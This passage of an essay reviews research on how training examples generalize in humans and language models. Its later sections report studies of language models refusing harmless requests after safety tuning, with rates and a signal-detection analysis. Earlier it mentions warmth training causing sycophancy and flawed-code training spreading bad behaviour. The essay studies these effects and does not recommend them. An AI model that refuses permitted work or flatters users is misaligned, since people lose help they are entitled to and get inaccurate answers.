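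Some of the spread followed associations that hardly anyone would endorse. The original model picked starboard (the right-hand side of a ship) over port 47% of the time, while versions trained on right-leaning economics picked it about 60% of the time. Versions trained on left-leaning economics were also more likely to turn left at a fork in the road. Neither group changed its preference between east and west, so the researchers suspect a shallow link between words, which a person would recognise as a pun.

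These findings are also hard to reconcile with the size principle, which favours the narrowest category that contains the examples. All 200 examples concerned economics. If economics made up a tenth of the possible topics, a Bayesian learner who assumed the examples were a random sample would favour "leans right on economics" over "leans right on everything" by 10²⁰⁰ to 1. GPT-4.1 still generalized broadly. This may be because fine-tuning trains a model to predict the answers from the questions but not to predict which questions are asked, so it doesn't train the model to treat the choice of topic as evidence of the value's scope.

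### Predicting how 49 values spread

Wynn and colleagues covered ten values but didn't check how learning one affected the others. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studies how training on one of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models affects the rest. This matters in practice because training on even a good value can have side effects. The paper cites earlier work in which models trained to be warmer became more sycophantic and made more errors.

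They trained four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 49 of the values, one at a time, and measured the effect on all 66. For each value they used either 4,000 preference pairs or demonstrations based on 5,000 prompts, which is far more than a few examples. They then tested the models on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. They measured spread as the change in how often a model sides with a value, divided by the largest change possible in that direction. If a model sides with kindness in 60% of the relevant scenarios, and in 80% after training on honesty, the score is 0.5, because kindness rose by 20 of a possible 40 percentage points. If kindness instead falls to 30%, the score is −0.5, because it fell by 30 of a possible 60 points.

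To predict these scores, the researchers used the models as they were before the training on values. For each value, they generated responses that supported it and responses that opposed it, and took the difference in the model's average internal activity between the two sets. They then checked whether training on one value had more effect on values with similar patterns of activity. The measured spread correlated at 0.45 with similarity of activity, but at only 0.05 with similarity between the values' written descriptions.

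The highest score a measure of this kind could have reached was about 0.89, because the spread is not symmetric, while similarity is. For example, training on honesty may raise kindness more than training on kindness raises honesty. The next table converts the three correlations into the percentage of the time one could correctly predict which of two randomly chosen effects is larger. The conversion is rough and assumes bell-shaped distributions.

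| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with spread | Correct about which effect is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Written descriptions | 0.05 | 52% |
| Internal activity | 0.45 | 65% |
| Best possible symmetric measure | 0.89 | 86% |

The activity measure is informative but wrong about a third of the time. Each score averages over roughly 340 scenarios, so a single case would be harder to predict.

Similarity between written descriptions was almost useless for predicting which values would support each other in these models. This result matters most to developers choosing what to teach, because they would naturally expect values that sound alike to support each other. Comparing the text of sample responses worked much better, though less well than comparing internal activity, so what a value leads a model to do seems to be a better guide than how someone defines it.

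The maps of which values are similar were also alike across models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to rate the same values for similarity, so we don't know how far this shared map matches people's. One comparison suggests that it differs. Groups of values formed from the models' internal activity matched the measured spread 2.6 standard deviations better than random groups did, compared with 1.6 for groups based on theories of human values.

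Generalization can be predicted much better for facts than for values. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) measured how easily a linear formula could read a known relation from a model's activity, then fine-tuned the model on a new relation built on the old one. In one small model, that measurement correlated at 0.93 with how well the new relation generalized. Generalization may be harder to predict for values because a model can satisfy a value in many ways, or because researchers have not found the right measurement yet.

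### What each view gains

People who think a few good examples are enough hold a view close to the persona account, in which the model already has the character and the examples only select it. But in the economics experiment, the 200 answers seem to have selected an existing outlook much broader than the stance the researchers wrote down. OpenAI used 80 answers to teach GPT-3 the company's positions on sensitive topics, but the test questions came mostly from the same topics, so a similar spread could easily have gone unnoticed.

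The same experiment supports the view that examples leave the value undetermined, since a lean limited to economics and a lean across all topics fit the 200 answers equally well. But similarity of internal activity predicted better than chance how the models would generalize beyond those answers. Measuring the learner's bias in advance puts a teacher in a much better position than discovering it afterward.

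The most useful evidence for the view that examples need reasons comes from Betley and colleagues' data in which the code was requested for a security lesson. The code still had flaws, but the harmless purpose stopped the bad behaviour from spreading. Supporters can argue that the reason changed which other cases the code resembled. However, in the later study, changing the format alone halved the effect, so an experiment on reasons also has to keep the format constant.

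There is also some support here for the view that boundary cases need a decision. If a few random tokens can turn a harmless answer into a harmful one, the model has no stable position on that question to discover. However, none of these studies selected disputed cases, so they show how far a value spreads but provide little evidence about where it stops applying.

### Predictions for named cases

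A direct test would make predictions about particular boundary cases before training. Researchers could collect a few hundred disputed remarks and ask people twice whether each is tactful, to measure how stable their answers are. Other people would rate how similar each remark is to the lessons. The researchers would then measure the untrained model's sense of similarity, publish each theory's prediction for every remark, and then train the model.

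The most informative remarks are those on which the theories disagree. The table gives three kinds, with the spread that each theory predicts.

| Remark | Distance from the centre | Similarity to all lessons | Selected character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost identical to several unusual lessons, unlike the others | little | much | depends on the character |
| Midway between two groups of lessons | much | little | depends on the character |
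| On a new topic, but plainly what a considerate person would say | little | little | much |

Each remark would need perhaps 20 rewordings, because a single wording could give a misleading answer. The researchers would score the prediction for each remark separately and compare the predictions with a forecast that training changes nothing.

If people's similarity ratings predicted the model's answers as well as its internal activity did, a teacher could rely on ordinary judgment about which cases are alike. If only the internal activity predicted the answers well, the teacher would have to measure the model first and choose lessons based on the results. If neither beat the simple forecast, similarity would explain how a value spreads across broad topics but could not be used to predict what the model will do with the poem.

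## Do more, more varied or borderline examples fix the boundary?

A parent who can't predict what a child will say about the poem can teach more lessons before the next one. These could resemble the first three, cover very different situations, or involve remarks that barely passed or barely failed. The experiments suggest that these three kinds of lesson have quite different effects, and that adding more lessons like the first three can move the boundary without making it more accurate.

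### Four examples or twelve

In *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* (2019), Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues tested the effect of the number of examples on its own. They showed people rectangles, each with a line inside, and called the rectangles by an invented name, such as "Wuggam". In a typical version, the line in every Wuggam was between 21% and 43% of the way across. Some people saw four Wuggams and others saw twelve, spread over the same range. Everyone then judged whether new rectangles were Wuggams, including some with the line further to the right.

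Seeing twelve Wuggams instead of four narrowed the category when people learned it alone, but widened it when they learned it beside another. In one experiment, 300 people saw only Wuggams, and those who saw twelve were about 13 percentage points less likely to accept the new rectangles just outside the range. In another, 382 people also saw four "Blickets", whose lines were between 73% and 87% of the way across. Those who saw twelve Wuggams were about 7 points more likely to call a rectangle in the gap between the two categories a Wuggam.

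The size principle predicts the narrowing. If Wuggams covered twice the range seen so far, at least one of twelve examples would almost certainly have fallen outside that range, while four examples could more easily have all fallen inside it.

The exemplar model predicts the widening because it adds up a rectangle's similarities to the examples in each category. Suppose a rectangle is equally similar to every Wuggam and every Blicket. With four of each, its probability of being a Wuggam is 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or 50%. With twelve Wuggams and four Blickets, the probability is 12 ÷ (12 + 4), or 75%.

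Neither model explains both results without changes. If a learner applies the size principle to each category separately, extra Wuggams should move the boundary closer to the Wuggams, even when there are also Blickets. An exemplar model can handle a single category by comparing total similarity with a threshold. But extra examples should then widen the category, or leave its width unchanged if the threshold rises with the number of examples.

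Hendrickson and colleagues suspect that people make different assumptions about where the examples came from. Someone who sees only Wuggams may assume that the experimenter picked them from among the Wuggams, so the absence of wider ones is evidence about how wide Wuggams can be. Someone who sees both kinds may assume that the experimenter picked objects at random and then named them. The range of the examples is then weaker evidence of the category's limits, and the larger number of Wuggams suggests that Wuggams are common.

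A third experiment, with 298 people, supports part of this explanation. People who read that all 16 objects were a random selection widened the category as before. Those who read that a helpful teacher had chosen the eight extra Wuggams answered much like people who had seen only four. If they had fully applied the size principle, they would have narrowed the category, but they didn't.

A parent who teaches tact only through good examples, such as a dozen quiet, private corrections, risks teaching the child that tact means correcting people quietly and in private. If the parent gives twelve tactful remarks and four tactless ones, the child may instead become more lenient about everything in between, even though none of the extra examples covered those remarks. If the examples are confounded, as in the Deep Value Benchmark, adding more may change nothing.

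Very small sets of examples can also limit generalization. *Examining the effects of time of day and sleep on generalization* describes experiments in which people learned about invented satellites. Those who saw fewer examples per category didn't reliably generalize to new satellites. They may have memorized individual satellites without noticing what they had in common, although their test was also shorter and may have missed a weak effect.

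### The same lesson, a different question

Hendrickson and colleagues found the widening only when people had to choose between the two names. When people rated how likely a rectangle was to be a Wuggam, the change was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In *Is Generalization General?*, Lee, Wills and Schlegelmilch (2026) offer a reason. They taught people that one shade of grey was an "Agog" mineral and that another wasn't, then asked 277 of them about eight shades in different ways.

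Yes-or-no decisions produced a sharper boundary than ratings did. Asking people to choose between the two labels also changed which shades they considered the best examples. If the lighter of the two taught shades was Agog, most people treated even lighter shades as at least as clearly Agog, as though they had learned the rule "lighter means Agog". When the question mentioned only Agog, about 20 percentage points more people favoured the shade they had studied and were less sure about shades beyond it, as we would expect if they were judging by similarity.

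Where a learner's boundary appears to be therefore depends partly on how the learner is tested. A child might seem to follow a rule when a parent asks "Was that tactful or tactless?" but to rely on remembered cases when the parent asks "Was that tactful?"

The wording of the lesson also mattered. In a second experiment with 245 people, Lee and colleagues told some that the minerals belonged to a category and others that they led to an outcome. The category group treated "not Agog" as the mirror image of "Agog" more than the outcome group did. If this carries over to values, a child who learns which remarks are tactless may judge borderline remarks differently from one who learns which remarks will upset people.

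### Clustered lessons and varied ones

Bowman and Zeithamova, who had worked on the Febbles and Badoons study, later varied both the number of training examples and how close they were to the prototype. People who trained on examples close to the prototype learned the categories more easily and generalized better, even to the new animals furthest from it. The number of examples made little difference. In one of the two experiments, people who trained on examples far from the prototype performed at chance, and nearly half showed no clear strategy.

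One possible reason central examples help with distant cases is that they make the relevant features easier to find. If each example differs from its prototype on one of eight features, a feature points to the right category 88% of the time on average. If each differs on three, that falls to 63%, and a learner with only a few examples can easily mistake a coincidence for a pattern.

Chen and colleagues note that training examples close to the prototype led more people to rely on prototypes, while more scattered examples led more people to rely on individual examples. They argue that the single robot they added to Medin and Schaffer's category B also led more people to rely on prototypes, because it made the category more coherent.

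Other results suggest that variety helps. *The Transfer of Object Learning after Training with Multiple Exemplars* reports that people who practised recognizing everyday objects from four different pictures of each did better on new pictures than people who practised with one picture of each. But this comparison changed both the number of pictures and their variety. All four pictures were also probably clear examples of the object, so the result doesn't conflict with the finding about central examples.

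Variety can also make a learner less discriminating. Hahn, Bailey and Elvin found that people who learned a diverse category were less sensitive to differences between cases than people who learned a clustered one. In the exemplar formula, this is a lower value of *c*. If each mismatch between two remarks multiplies their similarity by 0.4 instead of 0.2, remarks three features apart keep a similarity of 0.064 instead of 0.008, so the learner applies the lessons to more cases. But the learner also distinguishes less well between the kind, unasked, public remark that the teacher labelled tactful (1010), which drops from 0.92 to 0.78, and the blunt one (1000), which rises from 0.42 to 0.47.

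### The case halfway between

The exemplar model gives a counterintuitive answer for a case halfway between a tight category and a spread-out one. Suppose a new case lies 10, 11 and 12 units from three examples of the tight category, and 10, 20 and 30 units from three examples of the spread-out one. With *c* at 0.1, its total similarity is 1.00 to the tight category and 0.55 to the spread-out one, so the model gives the spread-out category only a 36% chance. But the new case is 11 standard deviations from the centre of the tight category and only two from the centre of the other, so a learner who takes spread into account should choose the spread-out category.

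Psychologists call this choice the *category variability effect*. In the classic example, Rips's choice between a pizza and a quarter, people already knew which category varies more in size. Stewart and Chater, in *The Effect of Category Variability in Perceptual Categorization*, tested whether people would do the same with unfamiliar categories. Their 64 students learned to sort circles by the position of a dot on the edge. The dots in one category were more than twice as spread out as those in the other. The table shows how often the students put the midpoint case in the more variable category.

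| | Examples one at a time | Examples all together |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 25% | 51% |
| Hint that one category varies more | 37% | 74% |

People who saw the examples one at a time, as children usually do in lessons, responded as the exemplar model predicts. People favoured the more variable category only when they saw all the examples at once and knew to look for a difference in spread.

Averages may also hide the effect. Yang and Wu (2014), in *Category variability effect in category learning with auditory stimuli*, taught 41 students two categories of musical tone and found that, overall, they favored neither category for the tone midway between the two. But the students fell into three groups. Eleven put the midpoint tone in the more variable category about three-quarters of the time, and twelve put it in the less variable one about as often. The other 18 mostly repeated the category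 they had given the previous tone.

All three groups had learned the examples well, but as Yang and Wu point out, a boundary anywhere in the gap would separate the two categories perfectly. An example inside the gap rules out other positions for the boundary, while varied examples can only suggest where it lies, and only if the learner notices the variation.

### Near misses

Around 1970, the computer scientist Patrick Winston wrote a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from descriptions of toy blocks. Besides arches, he showed it *near misses*, arrangements that failed to be arches because of one small difference. In one, the two upright blocks touched. Since nothing else had changed, the program concluded that the uprights of an arch must not touch. Additional examples of ordinary arches would only have shown that uprights can stand apart. If the near miss had also lacked a top,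 the program couldn't have told which difference mattered.

We can use the teacher's nine remarks to work out what such an example does in the exemplar model. In the earlier table, the untaught case nearest to a toss-up was the true, unasked, blunt, public remark (1000). It differs only in kindness from 1010, which the teacher called tactful, so labelling it tactless creates a contrasting pair. The new table compares adding this borderline example with adding a typical one, the true, requested, kind, private remark (1111). The last column shows what happens if the teacher labels 1000 tactful instead.

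| Remark | Nine examples | Add 1111 as tactful | Add 1000 as tactless | Add 1000 as tactful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, unasked, blunt, public (1000) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| True, unasked, blunt, private (1001) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| True, unasked, kind, public (1010) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Mistaken, unasked, kind, public (0010) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| True, asked for, kind, private (1111) | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

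The typical example changes almost no judgment except the one about itself. The borderline example shifts the judgment of a similar untaught case, the blunt private remark, from probably tactful to about equally likely to be tactful or not. But its influence weakens quickly and barely reaches remarks that differ from it in two features. Settling a long boundary this way would take many borderline examples.

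Labelling the blunt remark tactless also makes the learner less sure about the kind one beside it, whose score falls from 0.92 to 0.81. This happens because a learner who only adds up similarities treats the pair as two similar cases with opposite labels. More usefully, Winston's program worked out what the difference meant. Suppose the child notices that only kindness changed and pays more attention to it, so that a mismatch in kindness multiplies similarity by 0.05 instead of 0.2. The kind remark's score then recovers to 0.93, and the blunt one's falls to 0.07.

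The last two columns also show that reversing the label moves the borderline remark from 0.18 to 0.75. People often change their own answers about borderline items, so a single label from one person on one day is an unreliable basis for a boundary.

### Models that refuse too much

In language models, this problem is best documented in the refusal of harmful requests. In 2023, Federico Bianchi and colleagues reported in "Safety-Tuned LLaMAs" that adding a few hundred safety examples to a model's ordinary training data made it much safer, but adding too many made it also refuse harmless requests that merely looked dangerous, a fault known as *over-refusal*. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced the same year, measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

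More recent models can still develop the same fault. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other questions about politics. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on refusals of manipulative requests. Its refusal rate on such requests rose from 9% to 85%, and its rate of unsafe answers on three general tests of harmful requests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%.

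This resembles the experiment with Wuggams and Blickets, in which extra examples with one label made that label more likely for the cases in between. The mechanism may be different, but here too, a large set of refusals mostly teaches a model to refuse, and it needs contrasting examples to learn when not to refuse.

### Telling cases apart or just refusing less

A model can refuse fewer harmless requests because it has become better at recognizing them, or because it has become less willing to refuse anything. Psychologists separate these with signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied it to refusals. If *H* is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then

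discriminability d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower criterion means it refuses more of both kinds.

System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation, shifted the criterion in the same direction in all 13 models tested. The average criterion was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering. With d′ at 2.4, roughly the average in the study, switching from the first kind of prompt to the second would lower correct refusals from about 82% to 74% and false refusals from about 7% to 4%. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on d′, and making them more explicit mostly made models refuse more.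 The ten open models responded to 850 requests under each prompt, but three leading commercial ones responded to only about 30, so their figures are rough.

Instructions of this kind seem to move the boundary more than they sharpen it. Training on borderline examples may do better.

### Training on both sides of the line

López-Ávila and colleagues also built pairs of political requests on the same topic, one asking for something manipulative and the other for something harmless. They added such pairs to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 other pairs. The first two rows below give their results. The d′ values and the third row come from applying the formulas above to those results.

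| | Refuses the harmful request | Refuses the harmless request | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without pairs | 91.9% | 32.9% | 1.84 |
| Trained with pairs | 87.7% | 4.2% | 2.89 |
| If the model had only become less willing to refuse | 54% | 4.2% | 1.84 |

The model became less willing to refuse, which explains only part of the change. If it had been no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, it would have refused only about half of the harmful requests once its false refusals fell to 4.2%. This result is the clearest evidence that examples close to a boundary can teach a model where the boundary is.

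However, this result comes from one small model and one topic. The test pairs came from a separate collection of prompts, but the same procedure generated them, so they may share a style with the training pairs. Some of the test pairs were also clear cases rather than borderline ones. The labels came from that procedure rather than from people, so the result doesn't show how the model handles requests that people disagree about.

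Two other methods change which requests a model treats as alike. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) first trains a model to separate its internal representations of harmful prompts from those of prompts that only look harmful, pushing hardest on the pairs it represents most similarly. It then gives the model ordinary safety training. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) combines a similar step with the safety training itself. When the model learns from wrongly refused prompts, the method also keeps that learning from following the internal direction that leads to refusal. In the tact example, both methods try to make the child notice kindness, so that a harsh remark no longer affects how the child judges the kind one beside it.

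### What a gain at one boundary costs

For every 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful requests of this kind, training with pairs prevented about 288 false refusals but allowed about 42 more harmful requests through. If the two kinds of request are equally common, the training does more good than harm unless a harmful answer is more than about seven times as bad as a false refusal. If harmless requests are ten times as common, that threshold rises to about 70 times. The same training could therefore suit a civics tutor but be a mistake for a company that handles requests about weapons.

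Improvement at one boundary also doesn't guarantee improvement at another. López-Ávila and colleagues tried several kinds of harmless training data. The pairs mainly reduced false refusals on similar pairs, and a separate set of 11,955 harmless but dangerous-looking prompts mainly helped with similar prompts. Ordinary harmless conversations reduced over-refusal more generally, and worked better when the model had written the answers itself. In one comparison, the false refusal rate on XSTest was 15.2% with answers from another source and 5.2% with the model's own, though harmful answers rose modestly. The datasets differed in other ways too, so we can't be sure what caused each effect. The pattern still fits a similarity model, in which each borderline example mostly affects similar cases.

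Borderline examples can also teach things that the developer didn't intend. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) describes a model that learned from both harmful requests and harmless ones that looked harmful. In three pairs of requests with similar framing, it accepted the legitimate part, declined the risky part and offered a safe alternative. The researchers chose these pairs by hand from cases that the model got right, so they don't show how common this behaviour is.

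About 65% of the training answers to harmless requests ended with a hope that the answer had helped. After training, the model ended 20% of its safe answers to harmful requests the same way, while models trained only on safety data never did. The style of the answers to harmless requests had spread across the boundary to the answers to harmful ones. A developer who compares kinds of examples has to make sure that the examples don't also differ in style.

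The answers in those pairs also show that a boundary can separate responses other than refusing and complying. Gupta and Tanwisuth distinguish six kinds of response, including asking for clarification and giving limited, safe help. Training examples that include only "refuse" and "answer" don't show the model these options. Similarly, a child who learns only "say it" and "don't say it" may never think of offering to talk after class.

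### A fair comparison of examples

These studies leave the main question open because they rarely vary one thing at a time. To settle it, researchers could teach the same value with separate, equally sized sets of typical, varied and borderline examples, then compare the results on cases where they already know how much people agree.

To test this for tact, researchers might first ask 50 people to judge, on two occasions, whether each of 2,000 remarks is tactful. They would then build three training sets of 300 remarks. The first would contain clear cases that resemble each other, and the second would contain clear cases from many different situations. The third would contain pairs of disputed remarks that differ in one feature, with each remark labelled with the majority's answer. All three sets would match in length and style and have equal numbers of tactful and tactless remarks. A fourth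 set of 1,200 typical cases would show how much adding examples helps on its own.

The researchers would score each model separately on familiar clear cases, unfamiliar clear cases and disputed cases, and compare each score with the highest possible given how much people disagree. They would also calculate d′, treating the majority's answers as correct, to see whether a model had learned to tell the cases apart or had only become stricter or more lenient. They would ask each question in two forms to measure how much the boundary depended on the form of the question, and include questions about honesty to check whether a gain in tact had caused errors there.

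The result would be much easier to interpret if another copy of the model were trained on the same disputed pairs with the minority's answers. If the majority-label copy did well and the minority-label copy did not follow its labels, the examples would mostly have brought out a boundary the model already had. If both copies followed their labels on new disputed remarks, borderline examples could move the boundary to where the teacher wanted it.
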